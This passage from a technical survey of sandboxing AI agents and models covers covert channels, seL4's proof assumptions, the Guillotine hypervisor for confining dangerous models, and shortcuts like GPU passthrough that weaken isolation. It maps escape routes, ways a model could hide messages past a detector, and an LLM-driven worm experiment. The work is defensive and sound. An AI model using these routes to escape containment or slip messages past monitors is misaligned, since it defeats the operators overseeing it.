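The model is still useful for comparing designs because it shows which routes an attacker can use and which failures would open several layers at once. It leaves out how much damage an attack could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats potential damage as a separate component of risk and says it grows as agents gain capabilities and access.

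### Lampson's confinement problem

Information can leave a sandbox even when every layer works as designed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a service, a program written by someone else, and wants to stop it from passing the data to the service's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. In an agent sandbox, the operator is in the customer's position, the agent is the service, and an outsider who has planted instructions for the agent takes the owner's place.

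Lampson listed the leaks he could think of. A program can save the data in a file its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can also keep the data in memory until the owner calls the program, then return it. If the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, the program can encode a few bits in the amount charged.

Lampson's two subtlest examples use the operating system. Many systems stop one program from writing a file while another is reading it. A confined program with permission only to read such a file can therefore signal one bit by opening or closing it, because a program outside can tell whether it is open by trying to open it for writing. A confined program can also signal through the load it puts on the machine, as in the Stanford lecture's example of two virtual machines. Other programs add noise, but he pointed out that a suitable code can get the message through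 as long as the effect isn't zero.

He divided these channels into three kinds. Storage channels use something the system keeps, such as a file or its lock. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information out. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, were never meant to carry information. Later writers often use "covert channel" more broadly.

Lampson then looked for rules that would stop the leaks. A confined program must have no memory that lasts from one call to the next. If it were also forbidden to call other programs, it could not leak, but he rejected that ban as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. He instead required that any program it calls be either trusted or confined. The operating system can't be confined, so it has to be trusted.

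For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer decides in advance what the program puts into them. For instance, the customer could fix the bill beforehand. The system would also have to make the program's effect on the machine match a set pattern, by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk reads. Lampson acknowledged that this might use a lot of computing resources. His less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

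Limiting how fast data can leak may be enough to protect a large model's weights, but not a short secret such as a password. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four minutes, while a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years.

Performance shortcuts tend to create the channels Lampson wanted to close. Sharing caches and disks saves money because it lets one program use capacity that another leaves idle, but it also lets each program detect the other's activity. Reusing a container for several tasks, as DeepSeek does for GPU work, conflicts with his rule about memory, because anything the cleanup misses can pass from one task to the next. Steven Lipner, commenting on Lampson's paper in 1975, thought designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little sacrifice. According to a lecture summary from Purdue University, he concluded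 that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably.

### What a proof covers

An operating system is easier to trust if someone has proved that it does what its designers intended. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel that provides only basic services and leaves most drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. It can also serve as the base of a hypervisor. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code can prevent secrets from leaking between partitions of a machine, subject to a list of conditions.

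Their work builds on a proof that the C code behaves as an abstract specification says it should. For every starting state s and sequence of steps a:

execution(C, s, a) ⊆ execution(A, s, a)

Here C is the C code, A is the specification, and each side is the set of states the steps can reach. The C code can therefore never do anything the specification forbids. This proof took about 25 person-years. A second proof showed that a program can change only what its permissions allow. Murray and colleagues then proved the information-flow result in another 51 person-months, mostly by reasoning about the specification, which is much simpler than the code.

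The proof assumes that every program that runs after startup may be malicious and collude with the others, and that all of them may know the kernel's code. Proving security against such programs exposed leaks that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so one partition could learn whether another still held a reference. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of each such reference in a place no partition can reach, so that the kernel never deletes the object and partitions have no deletion to observe.

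That requirement is one of the proof's conditions. The proof also assumes a single processor with every device interrupt disabled except the timer's, so drivers have to keep checking their devices for activity. It assumes that communication channels between partitions don't change after startup, and that the startup code, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code work correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but the seL4 project warns that not every proved property holds on every platform and configuration.

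Devices are a serious problem for AI servers. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or behave correctly, since they could otherwise overwrite the kernel. A developer explains on the seL4 mailing list that the kernel doesn't check this, so whoever builds the system has to. AI servers can hardly do without GPUs and fast network cards, which depend on direct memory access. An IOMMU could restrict where these devices write, but Murray and colleagues' proof doesn't cover one. The operator of a GPU server therefore has to trust hardware and driver code outside the proof, or extend the proof to cover them.

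*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that seL4's verification also has no concept of time and so supports no claim about timing channels. Murray and colleagues knew of some of these channels. For instance, a partition could overrun its turn by making a system call just before the turn ended, and partitions shared caches.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, has since built defences that divide some caches between partitions and clear others at each switch. The kernel also waits until a fixed time before starting the next partition, so that the length of the switch doesn't leak information. These measures all reduce capacity or take time. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* says that even with these defences, complete protection is impossible on present hardware, because processors give the kernel no way to clear or divide some of the shared state.

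The proof of these defences is unfinished. The group planned to add to the specification a record of every memory address the kernel touches, then prove that those addresses always belong to the right partition. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reported that the change caused more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, not counting those the group had already repaired. Many of those proofs assumed that nothing changed at steps that now update the record.

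A verified layer fails mainly if one of the proof's conditions is false or the proved property leaves out something the operator needs. This can make it much less likely to fail than ordinary code. But an operator who connects an unrestricted device for speed breaks one of those conditions, and the proof can then no longer be used to judge how likely an escape is.

### How Guillotine separates a model from its hypervisor

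Mickens and colleagues respond to timing channels by sharing much less hardware. They presented Guillotine, a design for confining the model's own process, in 2025 at HotOS, a workshop for early ideas in operating systems. The design has four parts, which they call the microarchitectural, software, physical and policy hypervisors. The microarchitectural hypervisor is the hardware, and the policy hypervisor is a set of laws.

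On an ordinary server, a processor core switches between guest code and the hypervisor, so both leave traces in the same caches and other internal structures. Guillotine has model cores and hypervisor cores. After startup, a model core runs only the model's code. Each type of core has its own memory and caches, and no wiring connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory.

A hypervisor core, however, can access a model core. It can stop the model core, inspect or change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, or switch it off. It can also clear the model core's caches, in case the model has hidden information there for itself, and lock the core's memory settings so the model can't add or alter machine code. The lock is meant to stop a model from improving itself by rewriting its program, but alone it would not stop the model from writing new scripts for an interpreter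 that is already loaded.

The separation makes parts of the hypervisor simpler. Popek and Goldberg's theorem requires sensitive instructions to trap so that a hypervisor can step in. A Guillotine model core has no sensitive instructions, because nothing on it belongs to the hypervisor. The core also doesn't need a second set of page tables, and it handles its own timer and arithmetic errors. Mickens and colleagues argue that the software hypervisor could therefore be small enough for formal verification, citing seL4 as evidence that this is feasible.

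The model reaches everything outside its own cores and memory through ports. A port is a permission to use one particular device, and the hypervisor grants it. When the model needs a network card, a disk or a GPU:

1. The model core writes a request into a memory region that it shares with the hypervisor, then interrupts a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request.
3. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor core operates the device itself.
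4. The hypervisor core writes the result into the shared region and interrupts the model core.

The hardware limits how often a model core can interrupt the hypervisor, so a flood of requests can't tie it up. Mickens and colleagues forbid SR-IOV, a technique that makes one physical device appear as several, so that each virtual machine can use its own without going through the hypervisor. They forbid it because the hypervisor must be able to monitor every exchange as it happens. Cloud operators use SR-IOV to avoid the overhead of that monitoring.

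A misbehaviour detector then decides whether the model is doing something dangerous. Mickens and colleagues leave its design open. It could filter what passes through the ports, or examine the model's internal calculations and change or stop them before they produce an answer. The detector is part of the trusted computing base, so an undetected attack counts as a failure of the sandbox.

When the hypervisor connects to another computer, it presents a certificate identifying itself as a Guillotine system, as a warning that a potentially dangerous model may be behind the request. Guillotine systems refuse connections from one another to keep confined models from working together to improve themselves.

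### Isolation levels, votes and law

Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

1. **Standard:** the model can use its ports under the normal restrictions.
2. **Probation:** the hypervisor limits inputs or outputs, records more of the model's activity, or both.
3. **Severed:** the model can't use any port, but its cores stay on so that investigators can examine it.
4. **Offline:** all cores lose power, and switches disconnect the power and network cables in a way that administrators can reverse.
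5. **Decapitation:** the system goes offline and damages its cables, so that someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or some other physical means destroys the cores and the equipment around them.

Seven administrators share control of the console that sets the level. At least five must agree before the system moves to a less restrictive level, but three are enough to make it more restrictive. A model that manipulated four of them could not loosen its own restrictions or stop the other three from tightening them. It would need five to do either. The drawback is that any three administrators can shut down the service, even without a good reason.

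The software hypervisor can tighten the restrictions without a vote but can't relax them. The console and the hypervisor cores exchange regular signals, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. It also goes offline after an unexpected hardware error or a failed internal check.

These rules address a weakness of ordinary stacks, where a single stolen administrator password can undo several layers. They work only if someone or something detects the problem in time. Cutting the cables can stop a model from sending more data, but it can't recall what has already left. Destroying the original servers won't stop a copy of the weights that an attacker has already moved to another machine.

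The legal layer is needed because a sandbox can't contain models that run outside it. Mickens and colleagues want governments to require Guillotine-style confinement for models that pose systemic risk, a category in the European Union's AI Act. Regulators would specify how to build the hypervisors. They could check whether a model's source code uses Guillotine's ports, or send an electronic query to which approved hardware would return proof of its identity and software. Inspectors would also visit data centres to look for tampering and test the physical switches. Companies that complied could receive some protection from liability if their models still caused harm, which would offset part of the cost.

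### What the design leaves untested

Guillotine can't yet serve as an example of a working sandbox. Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or measurements, and the design depends on a kind of processor that no one had built when they proposed it. *Governed MCP* (2026), a later paper on controlling agents' tools, mistakenly describes Guillotine as a hypervisor for commodity processors with virtualization features.

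Guillotine's strongest feature as a design is that it gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory. This removes much of what connects a guest to its hypervisor on an ordinary server, including shared caches. The model and the hypervisor still share the memory region for requests, so the code that reads those requests has to withstand deliberately malformed ones. The model can also measure how long each request takes, which may reveal something about the hypervisor's workload. Lampson's remedy would be to give every answer a fixed delay, which would slow the system further.

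The model's answers are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. A useful model has to send text to people or programs outside, and it could hide information in harmless-looking wording. The hardware does very little to prevent this. The hypervisor can read and change everything that passes through a port, but it can't block a hidden message the detector misses.

GPUs do most of a model's arithmetic, but Guillotine treats them as devices outside the model cores. A request to a GPU may contain a program for it to run, and Mickens and colleagues don't say how a hypervisor core would decide whether such a program is reasonable. The hypervisor cores also have to drive GPUs that access memory directly. A proof like seL4's would require the developers to verify the driver or otherwise guarantee that the GPU never writes to the hypervisor's memory.

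Then there is speed. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make a model more expensive to run, but they give no figure. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the hypervisor adds 5 microseconds to each GPU request and that the model needs 1,000 requests, one after another, to produce a token, which is a word or part of one:

1,000 × 5 microseconds = 5 milliseconds per token

If Guillotine added 5 milliseconds per token to a model that would otherwise take 20, output would fall from 50 tokens a second to 40, and a 1,000-token answer would take five seconds longer. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, in a system where the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. That delay came only once per connection because the sandbox confined the agent's tools while the model ran elsewhere, whereas Guillotine could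 add a similar delay to every token.

Batching would reduce the cost. Let n be the number of requests per token and b the number that the model submits together. If h is the time to pass control between the cores and i is the time to inspect one request, then:

added time per token = (n ÷ b) × h + n × i

Suppose passing control takes 4 of the 5 microseconds and inspection takes 1. Submitting the 1,000 requests in batches of 100 would cut the added time from 5 milliseconds to 1.04 milliseconds. Larger batches would save little more, because the hypervisor would still have to inspect every request. A server can also generate tokens for many users in the same pass, which would spread the work of checking over more tokens, though each user would still wait for the checks.

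The inspection could add less overhead if the hypervisor approved a standard batch once and recognised it afterwards. That would work best for the fixed sequence of calculations that a model repeats for every token. But the more work a batch contains, the longer the GPU runs between checks. With 100 requests in a batch, the hypervisor can't use the result of the first to decide whether to allow the second, and it may be unable to intervene until the GPU has finished all 100.

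## Shortcuts through the layers

Guillotine would make a hypervisor core carry out every device request. Operators with GPU workloads often connect the sandbox directly to the device instead, because checking every request takes time. Files, network traffic and memory have similar shortcuts. Some remove a layer from a request's path, while others keep the path unchanged but let sandboxes share the underlying memory or processor cores.

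### Giving a virtual machine a real device

A virtual machine normally reaches hardware through devices that its monitor emulates. This suits disks and network cards, whose basic jobs are easy to imitate in software. A modern data-centre GPU is far too complicated to imitate at a useful speed, so a virtual machine that needs one often gets the physical device through passthrough. On a Linux host, the setup has three main steps:

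1. The host's own driver releases the device, and a kernel component called VFIO takes it over.
2. The hypervisor maps the device's control registers into the guest's memory. The guest's driver can then send commands by writing to those addresses, without a VM exit.
3. The host fills the IOMMU's tables with the guest's memory layout, so the device can use the guest's addresses but can't reach memory outside the guest.

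The monitor still handles the device's configuration, but commands no longer pass through it. The guest kernel can therefore send the hardware almost anything, including malformed input for the device's firmware. The processor's page tables still keep guest code out of host memory, but only the IOMMU prevents the device from accessing that memory.

The IOMMU can separate only devices whose traffic passes through it. Two devices behind the same bridge may be able to send data to each other without going through the IOMMU. Linux therefore sorts devices into IOMMU groups and won't give a guest one device from a group while the host is still using another. A device may also keep data or altered settings after the guest shuts down, so the host has to reset it before giving it to the next guest.

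Passthrough usually increases memory use as well. The device could write to any part of the guest's memory at any moment, so the host has to keep all of that memory in place and can't give idle pages to other sandboxes. This suits agents poorly because they spend most of their time waiting for the model.

A guest with its own network card also bypasses the host's firewall, because its packets go from guest memory to the card and onto the network without passing through the host kernel. The operator has to enforce network rules on the card or at a switch outside the machine.

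### One card presented as many

Ordinary passthrough gives a whole device to one guest. SR-IOV avoids this by making one card appear as several. The host keeps the full set of controls, called the physical function, and creates virtual functions, each with its own registers, queues and identifier. The identifier lets the IOMMU apply a separate table to each virtual function. A guest then drives its virtual function directly, as it would a whole card.

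SR-IOV removes the software switch in the host kernel that normally passes packets between virtual machines and the physical card. The card does the switching instead, and Guillotine forbids SR-IOV because the hypervisor can't monitor what happens there. The IOMMU still confines each function's transfers to the right guest's memory, but separation inside the card depends on its hardware and firmware. A flaw there could expose one guest's traffic to another even if the hypervisor and the IOMMU worked correctly. The guests also compete for the card's bandwidth, which gives them a possible covert channel.

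GPUs can use the same technique. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* describes SR-IOV as the only model NVIDIA supports for virtual GPUs on its current data-centre cards. The host still runs NVIDIA's management software, so an operator has to trust that software as well as the card and the IOMMU.

### Clearing the IOMMU's mappings late

An IOMMU caches recent translations, as a processor does. When a driver finishes with a buffer, the kernel removes the buffer's translation from the table, but the IOMMU may still hold a cached copy. In Linux's strict mode, the kernel waits for the IOMMU to discard that copy before reusing the memory. In lazy mode, the kernel has the IOMMU discard many copies at once, which is faster.

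After a network card delivers a packet, the driver releases the buffer, and the kernel may give the same page of memory to another program. In lazy mode, the card can still read or overwrite that page until the kernel next clears the IOMMU's cached permissions, usually a fraction of a second later. Confined code can exploit this only if it controls the card or finds a flaw in it. The IOMMU still blocks the card from memory it had no recent permission to use.

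Lazy mode mostly affects devices that the host's own drivers operate, because those drivers may set up and remove a mapping for every transfer. A device in passthrough usually keeps the same mappings while its virtual machine runs, and VFIO clears them before the host reuses the memory. Linux also uses the name "passthrough" for a separate, faster and riskier setting that lets host-operated devices bypass translation altogether.

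### Five GPUs in a worm experiment

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, faced this choice when they needed to contain malware that used a language model to plan its own spread. They released it into a closed network of 33 virtual machines. The agent aimed to gain root access on those machines, which would let it disable any firewall or monitoring program inside them. Guan and colleagues therefore put all the enforcement on the host, outside the virtual machines. A firewall there blocked traffic by default, and a separate proxy answered web requests from stored copies.

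They chose KVM with QEMU because containers would have shared the host kernel with the agent. A smaller monitor, of the kind cloud providers use, would have exposed less emulated hardware, but it didn't meet their requirements. Five of the machines needed a GPU to run a language model, and others ran Windows. The host also had to share files read-only with the first copy of the agent, so that it couldn't rewrite its own source code.

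The five GPU machines used passthrough. Each GPU was alone in its IOMMU group, so no other device could offer a way around the IOMMU. Guan and colleagues still recorded this as a weaker boundary. The remaining attack they described would require the agent to defeat the IOMMU, use the GPU's memory access to take over the host, and then change the firewall.

Those three steps are not independent barriers, because a device that can write anywhere in memory can overwrite the host kernel, and whoever controls the host kernel can change the firewall. Nearly all the protection on this route therefore comes from the IOMMU. The network cards stayed virtual, which kept the firewall effective. If the researchers had passed physical cards through as well, the agent's packets could have bypassed the firewall.

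When Guan and colleagues describe the remaining risks, they say the machines have only virtio devices, which are simplified virtual devices designed for guests. This is slightly inconsistent with their explanation elsewhere that the Windows machines needed an emulated network card and disk, which add to the code an attacker could target.

The agent never left the closed network, but this is weak evidence that GPU passthrough is safe. The researchers say it had shown skill at attacking applications and operating systems, not hypervisors or hardware. A review after the experiments found a gap in the firewall rules, not in the GPU path. One rule identified traffic by its claimed source address when it should have checked which virtual network the traffic came from.

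The virtual machines could also reach a model through a proxy on the host, which forwarded prompts to a model server and returned only text, without giving the guest access to the GPU. An operator whose sandboxes need only a model's answers can use a proxy like this instead of passthrough. The proxy wouldn't help an agent that has to write and time its own GPU code.

gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) notes that Google Compute Engine gives GPUs to its virtual machines in passthrough mode, and Google cannot know that everything its customers run on those machines is safe. Guan and colleagues' claim that cloud providers avoid direct passthrough for untrusted workloads is therefore too broad.

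### Forwarding GPU requests to the host's driver

gVisor takes a different approach. In an ordinary container, a program controls a GPU by sending ioctl requests to NVIDIA's driver in the host kernel. The Sentry does not reimplement that driver. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, it forwards selected requests instead:

1. The sandboxed program sends a GPU request, which the Sentry intercepts.
2. If the Sentry recognises the request, it copies the parameters into its own memory and replaces the program's addresses and file handles with its own.
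3. The Sentry sends the request to the host's driver and copies the result back.

Most of the data skips these steps. The program reads and writes it through memory that the driver maps directly into the program's address space, so the Sentry does not intercept these reads and writes.

This shortcut exposes part of the host's GPU driver. The rest of gVisor's protection stays in place, because other system calls still go to the Sentry. The seccomp filter around the Sentry also rejects any GPU request that gVisor's developers have not listed. By default, gVisor allows only the driver features for computing and basic management, and an operator has to enable graphics or video separately.

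Like any seccomp filter, this one can't check parameters held in memory, and one of NVIDIA's requests uses such parameters to carry many different commands. The Sentry can read the command and refuse one it doesn't recognize, but if an attacker takes over the Sentry, the filter can't tell those commands apart. gVisor's 2023 proposal describes this limit and lists extra isolation between GPU workloads as a non-goal.

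gVisor's developers acknowledge that it protects much less against flaws in NVIDIA's driver than against flaws elsewhere in Linux, and that it doesn't validate the memory buffers a GPU uses for direct transfers. It still keeps a GPU program's ordinary libraries and system calls away from the host kernel. This is a good reason to prefer gVisor to a plain container with a GPU, but it doesn't show that forwarding isolates as strongly as passthrough.

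The main difference is where NVIDIA's driver runs. With passthrough, it runs in the guest kernel, so an attacker who exploits a bug in it gains control of only the guest, but can then try to attack the hardware and the IOMMU. With forwarding, the driver runs in the host kernel and limits what the program can tell the hardware to do, but one exploitable driver bug may be enough to take over the host. Forwarding also lets several sandboxes share one GPU, and the driver then has to keep them isolated from each other.

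An operator can combine the two. Perot and Chen ran gVisor with eight NVIDIA GPUs on their rented Google machine. If Google still attaches GPUs the way the 2023 proposal describes, an attacker who exploited a flaw in the forwarded driver would control the tenant's kernel but not Google's host. Their demonstration also exposed more than it needed to, because they allowed every supported driver feature. The GPU guide advises caution because each extra feature exposes more of the driver.

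NVIDIA's *What is the best way to give a sandboxed agent GPU access* (2026) makes the stronger claim that adding a GPU to OpenShell, the company's own agent sandbox, relaxes no other isolation layer. The rules on files and network connections may well stay the same, but the agent runs in a container, so GPU access lets it reach a large driver in the host kernel, and those rules can't fix a bug in that driver.

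### Moving device work into the host kernel

Vhost can speed up a virtual network card without passthrough. Normally, the monitor reads packets from the guest's queue and passes them to the host's network code with a system call. With vhost, KVM instead wakes a thread in the host kernel that reads the queue and passes the packets on, so the monitor no longer has to wake up or make a system call for each batch.

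The monitor still creates the device and gives vhost a map of the guest's memory. Packets still go through the host's network code, so the firewall keeps working, unlike with a passed-through card. The newly exposed interface is the host kernel code that reads the guest's queue. An attacker who controls the guest kernel can write anything into that queue.

A bug in the code that reads the queue would leave an attacker inside a jailed process with Firecracker, but in the host kernel with vhost. Suppose, as an illustration, that Firecracker's queue code and its jail each have an independent 1 in 20 chance of failing. The chance of getting through both is 1 in 400. Moving the work into the kernel raises the chance to 1 in 20 if vhost's code is only as reliable as Firecracker's.

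Firecracker therefore handles network packets in its own process, and its vsock device is designed to avoid the kernel's vhost code. A middle option, vhost-user, gives the work to a separate process, which reads the queue from memory it shares with the guest. Kata's file-sharing program, virtiofsd, works this way. A bug in it may expose the guest's memory and any files the process can reach, but the attacker still has to defeat the host kernel to take over the machine.

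### gVisor's direct routes to files and the network

gVisor's longer route for a file read, in which the Sentry asks the Gofer to open the file, is no longer the default. gVisor (2023) introduced directfs, which lets the Sentry open files itself. The Gofer came from Google's internal systems, where sandboxes needed remote files but could not safely hold the passwords for them. The open-source version inherited the Gofer even though it mostly served files on the same machine, where there were no such passwords to protect.

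With directfs, the Gofer still prepares the container's file tree, but at startup it gives the Sentry an open handle to each mounted directory. The Sentry then opens files relative to those handles, without sending the Gofer a request each time.

The sandboxed program still can't make these host calls itself. The new exposure matters if an attacker takes over the Sentry. Without directfs, the seccomp filter stops a compromised Sentry from opening host files. With directfs, the filter has to allow this, though it forbids following symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The Sentry also receives the Gofer's rights to override file permissions. The remaining protection is the kernel's separation of file trees. The Sentry starts in an empty tree, and its handles don't let it climb above the directories it received.

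gVisor's developers accepted this because they considered Linux's separation of file trees strong enough. They acknowledged that they now depended less on the filter and more on the kernel, but concluded that the change came "without compromising security". Their current guide is more cautious. gVisor now describes turning directfs off as a change that "increases security" and costs speed. The guide is closer to the mark, because a compromised Sentry can send input to more of the host kernel when directfs is on, even if it never gets outside its own files.

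Some shortcuts improve performance without exposing more of the host. gVisor can also map a read-only image file, in a format called EROFS, into the Sentry's memory. The Sentry then reads the container's files from memory without making host filesystem calls, and if the sandbox has no other mounted directories, it doesn't need a Gofer. The code that interprets the image runs inside the Sentry, so a bug there would not directly compromise the host kernel.

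By default, the Sentry handles network traffic with its own complete network stack, the code that manages connections and divides data into packets. The host receives finished packets, as it would from a virtual machine. An operator can turn this stack off and use the host's instead, which is faster for some programs. The Sentry then turns a sandbox's network calls into network calls on the host.

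This exposes the host's connection-handling code and requires a looser filter around the Sentry. The Sentry still checks each call, and any firewall around the sandbox still applies. gVisor's developers offer the faster mode for demanding network programs and warn that it weakens isolation from the host. The warning fits gVisor's security model, which aims to limit how much of the host's system interface an attacker can reach.

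Perot and Chen also set gVisor to allow communication between the sandbox and the host through Unix sockets, which are local channels that appear as files. They needed this because one of their agents ran in one sandbox and sent commands through a socket to Docker in another. The Sentry does not check what a program sends through a socket, so the program at the other end has to refuse dangerous requests. The operator can limit the risk by choosing which directories, and so which sockets, each sandbox can access.

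### Sharing files and memory

Sandboxes can also affect one another without gaining a new route to the host. When several containers read the same file, the host kernel keeps one copy in its page cache, which saves memory and disk reads. The kernel still checks whether each sandbox may read the file. But a cached file loads faster than one on disk, so a sandbox that times its reads may learn which files other sandboxes have read recently.

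A virtual machine normally has its own page cache, which hides much of the host's cache activity from the guest. Some systems instead map a host file directly into the guest's memory, as Kata Containers can do with its guest image. The guest then reads the host's cached copy instead of keeping its own. This saves memory but lets the guest infer from read times which parts of the file the host has cached. A read-only mapping still prevents the guest from changing the file.

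Linux can also save memory when identical data didn't come from the same file. A feature called kernel same-page merging (KSM) looks for identical pages in different virtual machines and keeps one copy. If a guest writes to that page, the kernel first gives that guest a private copy, so no guest can change another's data. The copying slows the write, and this delay can reveal to the guest that another virtual machine held the same page.

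Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* advises operators who run workloads for several customers to disable this merging. It also recommends disabling swap, or using a secure form of it, because swap moves memory to disk when the machine runs short, and parts of a guest's memory could remain there after the guest is gone. Both recommendations limit how many microVMs fit on a machine, because merging and swap let an operator assign guests more memory in total than the machine has.

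Sandboxes may also share services outside the machine, such as a server that supplies software packages. If that server is compromised, kernel boundaries don't protect the sandboxes that rely on it from one another.

### Sharing a processor core

Many processors divide each core into two hardware threads, a technique called simultaneous multithreading (SMT). When one thread waits, the other can use the core's idle parts. An operator who puts different sandboxes on the two threads gets more work from the same processor. The sandboxes still have separate memory, but they share caches and execution units at the same time, which creates a side channel between them. Flaws in some processors have let one thread obtain data from the other.

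According to Flatcar, a Linux system built for containers, software can't fully prevent two families of Intel flaws while SMT is on. Flatcar still leaves SMT on by default for compatibility, because turning it off can slow a machine substantially and only some workloads need the protection. Agent sandboxes from different customers do need it, because their operator can't assume that code on one thread won't attack the other.

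Firecracker recommends disabling SMT on such machines. This advice later disappeared from the guidance, but Manwaring restored it in *docs*, with the explicit assumption that each tenant can run any code. Linux offers an alternative called core scheduling, which reduces performance less and lets two threads share a core only if the operator has marked them as mutually trusted. Core scheduling doesn't stop a sandbox from finding traces that the previous user left in the core's caches.

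These settings matter because a microVM doesn't supply the protection itself. Agache and colleagues included covert channels among the risks that Firecracker should guard against, but Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) found that it adds no defences of its own against attacks through shared processor hardware. Firecracker relies on the host and guest kernels and on the processor's microcode, the updatable instructions inside the chip. An operator who starts Firecracker on a badly configured host gets a separate guest kernel but may have little protection from another workload on the same core.

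On ARM processors, Firecracker's guests can also read the host's physical time counter directly. According to Firecracker's guidance, this is because Linux developers put performance ahead of the hypervisor's ability to intercept these reads. A precise clock makes timing attacks easier, though the counter doesn't give a guest access to anyone's memory.

### Starting many sandboxes from one snapshot

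A virtual machine normally starts its own kernel and then its programs. A snapshot skips this by saving a machine that has already started, including its memory, virtual devices and processor registers. Brooker (2022) describes how AWS Lambda uses one snapshot to start many copies of the same initialised microVM. If the host loads the saved memory from a shared file, it needs separate copies only of the pages that each microVM changes:

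memory used = S + n × d × S

Here S is the size of the snapshot, n is the number of copies and d is the fraction of memory that each copy changes. With a 2-gigabyte snapshot, 100 copies and 10 percent of memory changed, the total is 22 gigabytes instead of 200. These figures are illustrative and leave out the monitors' own memory.

The copies still run in separate virtual machines, and the shortcut gives them no new way to call the host. The danger comes from what they share. If the original machine had already created a password or an encryption key, every copy has it. Randomizing where programs sit in memory normally makes attacks harder, but the copies all start with the same layout, so an attacker who discovers it in one copy knows it in all of them.

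Random numbers are a less obvious problem. A computer generates them from a hidden internal state, and identical copies start with the same state. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* explains that Linux mixes in new information, such as timing data, whenever a program asks for a random number, so two copies don't simply get the same result. Firecracker's developers were unsure whether the results differed enough to be secure. As a precaution, they advised resetting the generator in every copy before the customer's code resumed.

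*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) proposed two remedies. The first lets a program mark sensitive memory for erasure when the machine pauses for a snapshot. The second, VMGenID, notifies the guest that it is now a copy. It gives the virtual machine a 128-bit random identifier that changes whenever someone clones the machine or restores it to an earlier state, according to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*. Linux has supported VMGenID since version 5.18 and adds new randomness to its random number generator when the identifier changes. Firecracker later added the device that notifies the guest of the change.

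This protects only programs that get their random numbers from the kernel. The 2024 FOSDEM talk *#snapsafety* warned that programs with their own generators could still produce identical sequences. Two such programs might choose the same encryption key or secret login token. Older Firecracker documentation therefore advised against using snapshots in production unless the operator had a way to keep each guest's data secret and unique.

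AWS leaves part of this work to its customers. Its *Working with snapshots* tells them to create secrets and unique identifiers after a microVM starts, and to reset any that the snapshot already contains. AWS also supplies a patched version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. For an agent sandbox, the safest time to take the snapshot is after installing the software but before adding any password or task data.

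### Reusing a warm environment

An operator can avoid startup by reusing a sandbox from an earlier task, a practice called warm reuse. Normally, the operator destroys the old sandbox and creates a clean one. With warm reuse, the operator cleans the old sandbox instead, which may include deleting temporary files and stopping leftover programs. The boundary around the sandbox stays the same, but the separation between tasks now depends on the cleanup removing everything the earlier task left behind.

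When tasks share a sandbox, malicious code from the first task could leave a changed tool for the second. During training, an agent that had tampered with a test program could make later attempts look successful too. A program left running could reach the next task's files and passwords without escaping, because the operator brings them into the same sandbox. DeepSeek's best-effort cleanup for GPU containers has this weakness, and it would have to cover the GPU's memory as well as ordinary files.

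The risk of reusing a sandbox depends on who uses it next. AWS Lambda keeps environments for later calls to the same function, so anything left behind normally stays with the customer who created it. Reuse across customers is much riskier. Operators can instead prepare clean sandboxes in advance and use each one once. Tasks then start just as quickly, without another task's leftovers, but the waiting sandboxes take up memory. Operators can also restore a clean snapshot after each task, provided they give every copy new secrets and random numbers.

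### Which layer each shortcut affects

Some shortcuts fit more than one category. SR-IOV, for example, skips the host's switch and also makes guests share a card. The table groups each shortcut by its main effect.

| Main effect | Shortcut | What confined code can newly reach or observe | What still protects other sandboxes and the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips a layer | GPU passthrough | The GPU's registers and firmware | Page tables and the IOMMU |
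| Skips a layer | Network-card passthrough | The card, and the network without the host's firewall | Page tables, the IOMMU and outside network controls |
| Skips a layer | SR-IOV | One virtual function of a shared card | The IOMMU and separation inside the card |
| Skips a layer | vhost | Queue-handling code in the host kernel | Guest memory limits, the host's firewall and the correctness of vhost's code |
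| Skips a layer | gVisor directfs | Host file calls, after a takeover of the Sentry | A looser filter and the kernel's separate file trees |
| Skips a layer | gVisor with the host's network stack | The host's connection-handling code | The Sentry's checks, a looser filter and the firewall |
| Thins a layer | gVisor's GPU forwarding | Selected parts of the host's GPU driver | The Sentry for other calls, and a filter on GPU requests |
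| Thins a layer | Late clearing of IOMMU mappings | Recently released memory, through a subverted device | The IOMMU for all other memory |
| Shares state beneath the layers | Host file cache | Timing that reveals which files others have read | File permissions and separate memory |
| Shares state beneath the layers | Merging identical memory pages | Timing that reveals matching data | A private copy when a guest writes |
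| Shares state beneath the layers | Two sandboxes on one core | Timing effects, and data on flawed processors | Separate memory, kernel defences and microcode |
| Shares state beneath the layers | Cloning from a snapshot | Secrets or random states that match another copy's | Separate virtual machines, and new secrets after startup |
| Shares state beneath the layers | Warm reuse | Files, programs or device memory from another task | The outer sandbox and the cleanup |

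## Measured overheads, and what shortcuts win back

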